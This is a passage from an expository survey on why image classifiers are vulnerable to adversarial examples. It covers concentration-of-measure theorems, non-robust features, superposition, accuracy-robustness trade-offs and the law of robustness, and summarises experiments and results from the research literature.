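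The errors in the $\alpha_i$ cancel out. Suppose half of the $\alpha_i$ are 0.4 and half are 1.2, so that all 500 are wrong. On the inner sphere the squares $z_i^2$ add up to 1, so $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2$ is a weighted average of the $\alpha_i$. A random point's squared length is split almost evenly between the two halves, so the average is about 0.8 and the answer is correct. An error requires at least 75% of the squared length to be in the coordinates with 1.2, which happens for about one in $10^{17}$ random points. But an attacker can raise that share from 50% to 75% by moving the point a distance of 0.26 along the sphere.

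Gilmer and colleagues also proved a version of the Gaussian result for the sphere. In $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))/\sqrt n$ for any classifier with error rate $\mu(E)$. For 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this limit is 0.10. They trained 60 networks of three designs, and all those with a measurable error rate were close to the limit. On this data, a network can therefore become much more robust only by becoming far more accurate. Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 would require cutting the error rate from 1% to about two in a million.

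The networks trained on the spheres were about as robust as their error rates allowed. But on MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set with 1% probability at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows errors about five times as far away as that network's.

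### When nearby errors are unavoidable

Several theorems extend the argument to more realistic data. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider images as points in a cube, with each of the $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier assigns at most half of the cube to some class, and the probability density of that class is nowhere more than $U$ times that of a uniform distribution. Then, with probability at least

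$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon},$$

a random image of the class is either misclassified or within a distance $\epsilon$ of an input that the classifier puts in another class.

If the class is spread evenly over the cube, $U=1$ and the probability is 99.97% for $\epsilon=1$. A distance of 1 is small, because opposite corners of the cube are 55 apart for 3,072 pixels.

But photographs are not spread evenly over the cube. If the images of a class fill only half the range of each pixel, their density is $2^{3072}$ times the uniform one, and the theorem guarantees nothing until $\epsilon$ reaches about 18, whereas changing every pixel by 8/255 moves an image by only 1.7. Real photographs probably occupy a far smaller part of the cube, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the data distribution, rather than the number of dimensions, is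 the main cause of adversarial sensitivity.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoid the assumption of a spread-out density. They suppose that a generator $g$ turns a vector of $d$ standard Gaussian numbers into an image, and that moving the vector by some distance moves the image by at most $L$ times as much. The Gaussian inequality then applies to the vectors. If no class makes up more than half of the images, the share of images with an adversarial example within $\eta$ is at least

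$$1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$$

For $\eta=2L$, this is 83%. If the images are scaled so that their average length equals that of the vectors, a typical image has a length of about $\sqrt d$. With $L=1$ and $d=10{,}000$, a change of 2% of that length would be enough to alter the label that any given classifier assigns to most images.

The same assumptions explain why attacks carry over between networks. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of the images. Fawzi and colleagues' bound for fooling both with the same change is then only $2\delta$ lower than their bound for fooling one, with a slightly adjusted condition on class sizes. Two accurate classifiers rarely disagree, so the guarantee for both is almost as strong as the guarantee for one.

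A theorem about any classifier also applies to human vision, yet people recognise photographs and are not fooled by such changes. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that either small changes exist that would fool people too, or no smooth generator with a high-dimensional input can describe natural images. The second seems much more likely for the tiny changes that fool ordinary networks. Images of different objects may form groups with large gaps between them, in which case a generator would have to jump between groups instead of changing smoothly.

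The definition of an adversarial example also affects what these theorems prove. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes two definitions. Shafahi and colleagues require only that the classifier assign the altered input to a class other than the original's. A perfect classifier can then have adversarial examples, because a small change may turn an image of one class into a real image of another. The other definition requires the altered input to fall in the set $E$ of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so a perfect classifier has none. The two definitions agree as long as the changes are too small to affect the correct label.

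Human vision is strong evidence that adversarial examples are not inevitable for photographs, but it doesn't affect the claim that a classifier can be both accurate and fragile. The Gaussian and spheres examples establish that claim without any assumption about how the classifier works.

### How concentrated real images are

A distribution is concentrated if every set with a noticeable probability is close to almost all the inputs. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether image datasets are concentrated in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They searched for a set $E$ with at least a given probability whose expansion $E_\epsilon$ was as small as possible. For changes limited per pixel, they grouped the most typical images into clusters, drew boxes around the clusters and used everything outside the boxes as $E$. A classifier that made its errors on $E$ would be the most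 robust one they could find for that error rate.

On CIFAR-10, one such set contained 5.94% of the test images and grew to only 18.13% when they expanded it by 8/255 per pixel. They also matched the error rates of networks that other researchers had trained for robustness in 2018 and 2019:

| Data and size of change | Error set found | After expansion | Robust network's error | Robust network's error under attack |
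|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, total length 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

In the first row, the network is close to the best the search found. In the other two, it is much worse, so concentration can't be the only reason the network is fragile.

Prescott and colleagues found even better error sets by using half-spaces. For CIFAR-10 and changes of 8/255, they raised the estimated limit on robust accuracy from about 82% to above 93%. An ordinary 18-layer network from 2026 with 90.47% test accuracy gets 0.01% of the images right under a strong attack of this size. The concentration of the images therefore accounts for almost none of its fragility.

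They also generalised the Gaussian inequality to inputs that vary more in some directions than in others, which helps explain the result. For such inputs, $\epsilon$ must be divided by the largest standard deviation. A half-space facing a direction with a standard deviation of 10 can contain 1% of the inputs and still be 23.3 from the centre. Images vary strongly in a few directions, such as overall brightness, so errors can lie far from most images.

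For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues used a half-space in the direction in which the digits vary most as the set of errors. They also tried a half-space in a direction in which the digits vary little. It contained only 0.01% of the digits, but their average distance from it was 0.084, nearly eighty times smaller than for the first half-space. A model with the second set of errors would score better on the test but be far easier to attack.

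The measured limits may be too optimistic because the search doesn't use labels. A set of unusually bright images could have a small expansion, but no sensible classifier would misclassify exactly those images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) agrees that concentration explains only a small part of the problem, but argues that any realistic limit must account for labels. Even if a good error set exists, a learning algorithm may not be able to find a classifier that has it.

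A more direct approach is to locate the decision boundaries of trained networks. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) searched for the nearest boundary to each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, then repeated the search in successive perpendicular directions, for 50 directions in total. The distance to the boundary grew slowly, and for an ordinarily trained network the image changes needed to reach it only became visible beyond the fiftieth direction. The boundary was usually also close in the directions between these.

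The regions of error near an image are therefore broad, unlike the scattered points suggested by Szegedy and colleagues' comparison with the rational numbers. But a random change has only about 1.6% of its squared length in these 50 directions out of 3,072, which helps explain why random noise does so little harm. Paiton and colleagues also found that the training method affected the distance and curvature of the boundary much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. This is hard to explain if the images alone determine how close the boundary must be.

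### Networks before training

Some of the fragility is present before training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, study convolutional networks with random Gaussian weights that sort inputs into two classes by the sign of their output. For any fixed input with $N$ values between −1 and 1, they prove that, with probability at least 95% over the weights, one gradient step reverses the sign, and that the bound on the step's length doesn't grow with $N$. If most of the input values are well away from zero, the input's length is of order $\sqrt N$, so the step's length as a fraction of the input's shrinks toward zero as images get larger.

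The proof compares the size of a random network's output with its slope. The output is at most some constant $a$ in size, while the slope in the steepest direction is at least a constant $C$. Within a distance of $2a/C$, the slope changes by at most $C/3$, so it stays at least $2C/3$. Following the slope for that distance changes the output by at least $4a/3$, which is enough to reverse its sign.

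The theorem requires a large image grid, smooth activation functions, and a fixed number of layers whose width doesn't increase too much from one to the next. The smoothness condition excludes ReLUs, though Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to extend to them. Earlier work had proved similar results for random fully connected networks, including ReLU networks. The new theorem shows that applying the same filters across an image doesn't by itself protect a network from adversarial examples.

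An untrained network doesn't generalise, and training could in principle move its boundaries away from the images. The theorem doesn't establish whether training will do this, but it suggests that adversarial sensitivity exists before training and remains afterwards, rather than arising as a side effect of fitting photographs.

### Why training can end at a fragile network

Even if robust solutions exist, gradient descent may not converge to them. Gilmer and colleagues started the network that squares its hidden units from weights that classified every point on both spheres correctly, then continued training it on a million points. The average loss on new points kept falling, but the worst loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps there were adversarial examples again. Because training lowers the average loss, it will increase confidence on ordinary points even if this introduces errors that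 almost never occur.

The implicit bias of gradient descent can also favour fragile networks. Suppose the inputs have 3,072 dimensions and fall into 100 clusters, 50 for each label. The cluster centres are perpendicular to one another, and each has a length of 55. Each input is a centre plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 per coordinate, so the noise is about as long as the centre.

A two-layer ReLU network can solve this task in two ways. It can have one hidden unit that responds to the sum of all the positive centres and another that responds to the sum of all the negative ones. Or it can have a separate unit for each cluster, with a threshold that keeps the unit silent unless the input is at least halfway towards matching its centre. With the outputs scaled to be 1 or −1 at the centres, the two networks compare as follows:

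| | Two units that sum the centres | One unit per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Error on new inputs | below one in 10 million | practically zero |
| Shortest change that moves a centre to the boundary with the other label | 5.5 | 39 |
| Smallest sum of squared weights, ignoring thresholds | 0.5 | 7.2 |

Both networks predict almost perfectly. But an attacker can fool the first by adding a little of every negative centre to an input and subtracting a little of every positive one. Each change is too small to reverse the predicted label alone, but together they do. In the second network, these small changes stay below the thresholds and have no effect.

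The fragile network needs far smaller weights, so a preference for small weights selects it. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) analyses two-layer ReLU networks trained on this kind of clustered data. It links gradient descent to solutions that generalise well but are easy to attack, even though robust networks could fit the same data. Later work uses the term "feature averaging" for the tendency to merge the clusters of a class into one direction.

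This account is attractive because it explains both generalisation and adversarial sensitivity by a preference for small weights, which prevents harmful overfitting but also merges the clusters. The result depends on the data, though. With two clusters instead of 100, both networks in the example would tolerate changes of up to 39. Photographs don't form neat perpendicular clusters, and image classifiers have many more than two layers, so the theory shows what can happen but doesn't yet describe what happens in real image classifiers.

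### Changes that stay among natural images

In pixel space, natural images probably lie on or near a thin curved surface called the data manifold. Almost every other pattern of pixels looks like noise. One popular explanation of adversarial examples is that a network behaves well on this surface but unpredictably away from it, where it had no training examples.

*A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this mechanism in an experiment that enlarged CIFAR-10 images by inserting rows and columns of pixels with fixed values. This raised the test accuracy of an 18-layer network from 90.47% to 95.63%. The inserted pixels never varied during training, so training did not discourage the network from responding steeply to changes in them. An attack that could change all the pixels reduced the accuracy to zero, but resetting the inserted pixels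 to their fixed values afterwards restored it to 86.25%.

The attack had therefore relied almost entirely on directions in which real inputs never vary. Test error can't reveal this weakness, because test images don't vary in those directions. The result doesn't show that the enlarged network is robust once its extra pixels are protected, because the attack took no account of the reset. An attacker who changed only the original pixels would probably do much better, since the ordinary network was almost defenceless even without inserted pixels.

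*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) finds that ordinary adversarial examples on image data leave the manifold, but others stay on it. Where the true manifold is unknown, the paper approximates it with a generative model. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites the examples that stay on the manifold as proof that leaving it can't be the full explanation.

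Robustness to changes on the manifold was clearly related to good generalisation, and training on adversarial examples from the manifold improved generalisation. This makes sense because such an example is an image that could appear in a test set, so it is also an ordinary error. But the spheres experiment shows that this relationship can be very weak. Every adversarial example in it was on the manifold, yet the network made no errors on 20 million test points.

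Changes that leave the manifold have no such direct connection with test error. Fawzi and colleagues prove that a classifier can, in principle, avoid the extra weakness by replacing each input with the nearest image the generator can produce and classifying that image instead. Its predictions on natural images would stay the same, and the smallest change of any kind that fools it would be at least half as large as the smallest change along the manifold that does. In practice, this requires an accurate model of natural images and a reliable way to find the nearest one.

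The 2018 experiments also showed that better generalisation doesn't have to reduce robustness to arbitrary changes. For a fixed network design, more training data improved predictions on new images without making the network easier to attack.

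## Features that predict well but break easily, and the cost of robustness

The geometry of the inputs and the implicit bias of training can both explain how an accurate network can be fragile, but neither explanation includes a specific feature of photographs that causes the fragility. Another explanation is that some patterns in the data predict the class well but are easy for an attacker to reverse. Training for accuracy alone would then favour networks that use these patterns, and the patterns that help them generalise would also make them fragile.

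### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe a simple task in which this happens. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one reliable feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1)$$

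Suppose $p=0.95$ and there are $d=3{,}072$ weak features, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, with $\eta=3/\sqrt d$, or about 0.054. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 52% of the time. But the average of all of them has a mean of $\eta y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. The average therefore has the right sign 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the reliable feature.

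Suppose an attacker shifts every weak feature by $2\eta$, about 0.11, towards the wrong class. The shift is only about a ninth of each feature's random variation, but it changes the mean of the average from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so the average predicts the correct class only 0.1% of the time. The same shift barely affects the reliable feature, which would have to change by more than 1 to switch sign.

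No classifier can avoid the problem in this task. After the attack, the weak features look exactly like those of the other class, so an attacked input whose reliable feature is correct looks like an ordinary input from the other class whose reliable feature is wrong. The two kinds of feature conflict in this way in about 5% of ordinary inputs, where the weak features are right, and in about 95% of attacked inputs, where the reliable one is right. A classifier with 99% accuracy can be wrong on only 1% of ordinary inputs, so it can follow the reliable feature in at most a fifth of the conflicts. It therefore gets at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%, of the attacked inputs right. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an accuracy of $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$.

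More training data can't help, because the limit applies even to the most accurate classifier possible. In the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, by contrast, a perfect classifier would also be robust.

One can still get a robust classifier by giving up some accuracy. Adversarial training finds the most harmful allowed change to each training example, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed examples. For a slightly larger $\eta$, Tsipras and colleagues prove that minimising the expected loss under attack leads to a linear classifier that ignores all the weak features. This classifier is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, so robustness lowers ordinary accuracy by about five points.

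They found similar behaviour in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. If feature $i$ has weight $w_i$, it adds $w_i\,\mathbb{E}[yx_i]$ to the average score for the correct class, while an attacker who can change each feature by $\epsilon$ can subtract $\epsilon|w_i|$. A feature is therefore worth using under attack only if its correlation with the label exceeds roughly $\epsilon$. The adversarially trained classifier gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a similar threshold, while the ordinary one used even very weakly correlated pixels. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did, so for this task at least, the choice of features explains the fragility.

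### Defining a non-robust feature

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, extended the idea to deep networks. They define a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive, and robustly useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

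is also positive, where $\delta$ ranges over the changes open to the attacker. A useful feature that fails this condition is a non-robust feature.

In the example above, the average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.95 after scaling, and the reliable feature has a usefulness of 0.90. Under attack, these values fall to −0.95 and 0.79. Ordinary training depends only on the values without an attack.

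Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two classes with Gaussian features, where adversarial training acts as if every feature were noisier than it is. Suppose one feature has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.025. The best classifier relies mainly on the second and is right more than 99.99% of the time, but a typical input is only 0.125 from the decision boundary. If we add 0.25 to both variances before calculating the weights, the classifier relies mainly on the first feature. The distance to the boundary rises to 1, and accuracy falls to about 98%.

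### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether real images contain predictive features that people can't see, Ilyas and colleagues built a data set in which only such features should be informative:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image they chose a target class, then made a small adversarial change so that the network assigned the image to that class.
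3. They replaced the image's label with the target class. To a person, the image still shows a dog, for example, but its label is now "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

In one version, the target class was random, so the visible object gave almost no information about the label. In the other, all images of a given class had the same target, so a network that learned from the visible object would name the wrong class on every test image. The changes to the CIFAR-10 images had a length of at most 0.5, less than a third the length of a change of 8/255 to every pixel.

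| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet photographs in a few broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed target class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks had never seen a correctly labelled image in the usual sense, yet they classified ordinary photographs far better than the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. The adversarial changes must therefore contain information that also helps classify unaltered images. The result for fixed targets is especially striking because a network that relied on the visible objects would have learned the wrong answers.

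Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the non-robust features from the training images. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same values as the training image in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the resulting images gave a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Fragility therefore depends on the training data as well as the training method.

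Another possible explanation for the relabelling result is that the adversarial changes contain faint traces of visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimates that robust features account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target version. The fixed-target version is harder to explain this way, because a model that relied on its visible objects would consistently predict the wrong class.

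*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) treats the experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Wallace trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it still generalised to the ordinary test set. A model's errors can carry information about the correct classes, perhaps because a dog misclassified as a cat often looks a little like one. This result weakens the inference from the accuracy figures to a distinct kind of invisible feature, though the second network must still find a pattern that holds in ordinary images.

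### Why attacks transfer

If non-robust features belong to the data, networks trained separately on similar data will tend to learn the same ones, so a change that reverses those features for one network will also reverse them for others. In the task with 3,072 weak features, shifting every feature towards the wrong class defeats any classifier that relies on their average, whichever sample it was trained on. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that adversarial digits carried over between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

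Ilyas and colleagues tested the explanation with five network designs. They trained each design on the fixed-target images made for a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary images. They also measured how often attacks designed for the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of the same design. The designs that reached higher accuracy after training on the relabelled images were also more vulnerable to the transferred attacks. Five designs is a small sample, and general similarity to a ResNet-50 could explain both results. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if transfer depends on shared features.

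### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that other adversarial examples don't have these properties. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the image in the direction that makes the target class more likely, while keeping it within the allowed distance. Nakkiran also required the image to stay correctly classified by ten other networks of the same design at each step, so the change had to exploit weaknesses of one network that the others didn't share.

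He then used each kind of attack to make a CIFAR-10 training set in which every class had the label of the next class in the list. A network trained on such a set can learn either the hidden pattern, which gives correct labels on ordinary images, or the visible objects, which give shifted labels.

| Attack | Fools the original network | Fools a newly trained network | Correct labels after training on the altered images | Shifted labels after training on the altered images |
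|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8/255 per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, 8/255 per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's changes fooled the original network almost every time but rarely affected a new one, and a new network trained on the changed images learned almost nothing about ordinary images. So an image can have both kinds of adversarial example nearby, and which kind one finds depends on the attack. The strength of the hidden pattern varied even for the standard attack. With changes of 8/255 per pixel, the network learned more from the visible objects.

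Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that Nakkiran's examples fit their account of transfer, since the changes that didn't transfer were also the ones from which networks learned nothing. The reply is fair, but it means that removing every non-robust feature from the data wouldn't be enough to make networks robust.

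Nakkiran also considers Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because any robust feature can be turned into a non-robust one that behaves identically on real data. Suppose one corner pixel is black in every photograph. Adding a thousand times that pixel's value to a useful feature doesn't change the feature's value on any photograph, but an attacker can reverse the new feature by brightening the corner slightly. The inserted pixels in the experiment by Bai and colleagues created a weakness of this kind. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition permits such combinations, but argue that their experiments support a stronger claim, because a network couldn't learn to classify ordinary images from changes to a useless pixel.

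### Fitting wrong labels

Networks can also become fragile by fitting noise. Nakkiran trained an 18-layer network to distinguish black images from white ones, using 10,000 images the size of those in CIFAR-10. Each pixel varied slightly at random, and 10% of the labels were wrong. With pixel values of −1 for black and 1 for white, a linear classifier would withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. The network was robust after a single pass over the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels. Once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to reverse its answer on almost every test image.

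The test images weren't especially close to the mislabelled ones. Two white squares with independent pixel noise are about 4.5 apart, while changing every pixel by 0.01 moves an image by only 0.55. To give neighbouring white squares different labels, the network's output had to change sharply in response to tiny differences, and it apparently did the same on new images.

The linear model of benign overfitting described earlier shows how this can happen without harming ordinary predictions. If its training set grows from 1,000 examples to 10,000, label noise still adds only about 1.1% of the noise variance to the error. But the weights that store the noise grow from a length of $10\sigma$ to about $32\sigma$, so an attacker can cause the same error by changing the input about a third as much. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) finds that the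 error under attack can grow without limit even when the true relationship between inputs and labels is robust.

In experiments reported in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), error under attack rose sharply as the share of wrong labels increased, while ordinary test error grew much more slowly. Stopping training early reduced both memorisation of wrong labels and sensitivity to attack. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that fitting randomly wrong labels guarantees some error under attack once the training set is large enough. It also reports that human labelling mistakes harm robustness less than uniformly random ones.

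Label noise can't fully explain adversarial sensitivity, because the networks trained on concentric spheres had no wrong labels to fit and still made errors close to most points. But label noise does show that overfitting can do damage even when the test score is good, so "benign" describes only its effect on ordinary error.

### Too many features for too few dimensions

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) traces fragility to how a network stores features. A layer with 20 units can represent at most 20 features as perpendicular directions. If most features are absent from any given input, the layer can represent many more by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap makes each feature look slightly active whenever others are present, and a negative threshold can usually remove this interference.

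Suppose 100 other features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. If an ordinary input contains three of them at full strength, they add at most 0.3 to the target, which a threshold of 0.3 cancels. An attacker can raise all 100 by 0.1 each, which adds 1 to the target and exceeds the threshold. This change to the features has a length of 1, the same as switching on a single feature fully. The resulting change to the image would look like noise, because the 100 features don't need to have anything in common except their overlap with the target.

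Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was present. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, though robustness temporarily improved when the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training made the networks less fragile but also reduced the number of features they stored. In one comparison, the average interference between features was twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

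The evidence for image classifiers is less direct. It comes from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that try to rebuild a layer's output from a few active features chosen from a long list. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained versions of an 18-layer ImageNet network than on ordinary ones, which suggests that the robust networks had less superposition. In the ordinary network, a strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128.

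The account by Ilyas and colleagues suggests another reason why robust networks should be easier to reconstruct, though Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of one. If adversarial training removes non-robust features, the network has fewer features, and a short list of active ones will describe it better. A decisive test would be to change the amount of superposition in a real image classifier and check whether its robustness changed, but Gorton and Lewis know of no way to do this. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also proposes superposition as an explanation, with experiments on toy models and public data sets.

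The two accounts differ on whether a wider network could become robust with less loss of accuracy. If fragility comes from packing features into too few dimensions, a wider network could keep the same features without the overlap. Extra width wouldn't help if fragility comes from features that an attacker can reverse directly, as in the task with 3,072 weak features.

### Adding robustness to see whether accuracy improves

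Adversarial training makes it possible to test the idea that robustness is what makes deep networks generalise. If ordinary networks predict well because they are robust, making them more robust should improve their predictions, or at least not harm them. Tsipras and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on the same networks:

| Data | Largest change per pixel | Ordinary training: accuracy | Adversarial training: accuracy | Ordinary training: robust accuracy | Adversarial training: robust accuracy |
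|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.31% | 99.36% | 29.45% | 95.05% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.31% | 97.37% | 0.00% | 89.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 92.20% | 89.64% | 0.99% | 69.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 92.20% | 86.54% | 0.08% | 57.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 92.20% | 79.57% | 0.00% | 41.93% |

On MNIST, training against small changes greatly raised robust accuracy but raised ordinary accuracy by only 0.05 points, or five images out of 10,000, which is well within chance. Feng and colleagues had earlier found a larger gain on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, each increase in the size of the changes used in training lowered ordinary accuracy further. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same decline on ImageNet photographs sorted into broad classes. With changes of size 8/255, including unaltered images in every batch recovered about five points of ordinary accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by about four.

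With few training images, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy, especially on MNIST. It acted like data augmentation, because the altered digits were additional examples of the same digits. As the training set grew, this benefit shrank, and adversarial training eventually reduced ordinary accuracy, because a network with plenty of data can learn from weak patterns that a robust network has to ignore.

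These results are strong evidence that robustness to worst-case changes is not why networks predict well on photographs. The more accurate CIFAR-10 network had no robustness at all to perturbations of size 8/255. The results don't contradict Xu and Mannor's theorem, which bounds the generalisation gap but not the training error. They also don't perfectly isolate the effect of robustness, because adversarial training also makes optimisation harder and may need a larger network.

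Comparisons between existing networks are weaker evidence. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) examined 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to attack. According to the formula fitted to one attack, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% cuts the size of the change needed to fool a network by about two thirds. The formula gives a size of zero at about 86% accuracy, so it can only describe the range of networks in the study. The networks also differed in design, which could affect both accuracy and robustness.

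Ordinary networks still had no defence against adversarial attacks in 2026. Bai and colleagues present their experiment with inserted pixels as an example of the trade-off, but their ordinary network had almost no robustness to lose even without those pixels.

### Why robust accuracy needs more data

Robust accuracy also has a generalisation gap, which is the difference between error under attack on new examples and on training examples. Tsipras and colleagues report that Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that closing this gap can take far more examples than ordinary learning, by a factor that grows polynomially with the number of input dimensions.

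A variation on the task with many weak features shows why. Suppose there are 3,072 features, each with a mean of either $0.2y$ or $-0.2y$ and a standard deviation of 1 around that mean. The learner isn't given the signs, so it estimates each feature's weight by averaging $yx_i$ over the training examples. The attacker can change each feature by 0.1.

| Training examples | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
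|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 98% | about 1% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | about 93% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With one training example, the errors in the weights are about five times as large as the correct weights. On a new input these errors mostly cancel, since they are as likely to help as to harm. An attacker can make them all harmful by matching the direction of each change to the input to the sign of the learned weight. More training examples shrink the errors until the attacker has little to exploit.

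This task has no trade-off once the learner has enough data. The attacker can move each feature by 0.1, which shrinks a mean of 0.2 but can't reverse its sign. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker could move each weak feature by twice its mean, and no amount of data could make the feature useful again.

Continued training can also reduce robust accuracy, a problem called robust overfitting. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding by Rice and colleagues that the loss under attack can keep falling on training images while robust performance on test images gets worse. In ordinary training, by contrast, networks can often fit every label and still predict well. A possible explanation is that errors near the training data rarely affect new images unless an attacker seeks them out.

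### How many weights a smooth fit requires

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness gives a reason why robustness might also need larger networks. It concerns how fast a function's output can change with its input. If $L$ is the largest change in output per unit of distance, $m$ the number of training examples, $d$ the number of input dimensions and $W$ the number of weights, then fitting noisy labels requires, up to constants and logarithms,

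$$L\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{md}{W}}$$

The argument resembles the proof of a capacity bound. When the input dimension $d$ is large, a function with a small Lipschitz constant $L$ takes nearly the same value on almost all random inputs. The probability that a fixed function differs noticeably from its average on a random input is roughly $e^{-d/L^2}$. To fit noisy labels, the function must differ in the right direction on a large share of the $m$ examples, which happens with probability roughly $e^{-md/L^2}$. A network with $W$ weights can represent about $e^W$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if $W$ is at least about $md/L^2$. Equivalently, $L$ must be at least about $\sqrt{md/W}$.

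For CIFAR-10, $md$ is about 154 million. A network needs about that many weights to fit noisy labels with $L$ close to 1, when inputs are scaled to a length of about 1. The construction by Zhang and colleagues needs only about 100,000 weights to fit the labels alone, so a smooth fit could require over a thousand times as many. This would help explain why very large networks are useful even though much smaller ones can fit the training data.

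The figure depends on several assumptions. The inputs must satisfy an isoperimetric condition, which holds for Gaussian inputs but may not hold for photographs. If photographs vary mainly in a few hundred directions, the relevant $d$ is much smaller. The labels must also contain noise, and the network must fit them with a training error below the noise level. Finally, the weights must be bounded so that small changes to them cause only small changes in the function. The law also gives only a necessary condition, so a network with enough weights for a smooth fit may still learn a rough one.

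More and colleagues describe how Wu and colleagues extended the result to any bounded distribution of inputs, where $L$ must grow at least in proportion to $m^{1/d}$. For CIFAR-10, with $m = 50{,}000$ and $d = 3{,}072$, $m^{1/d}$ is about 1.004, so the requirement barely constrains $L$ without the isoperimetric assumption.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how smooth fitting relates to robust accuracy on new data. More and colleagues take this up using squared error. If $\hat R$ is the training error, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the label noise and $\rho$ the size of the attack, they prove that

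$$\text{robust gap}\;\ge\;\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\rho\big)^2$$

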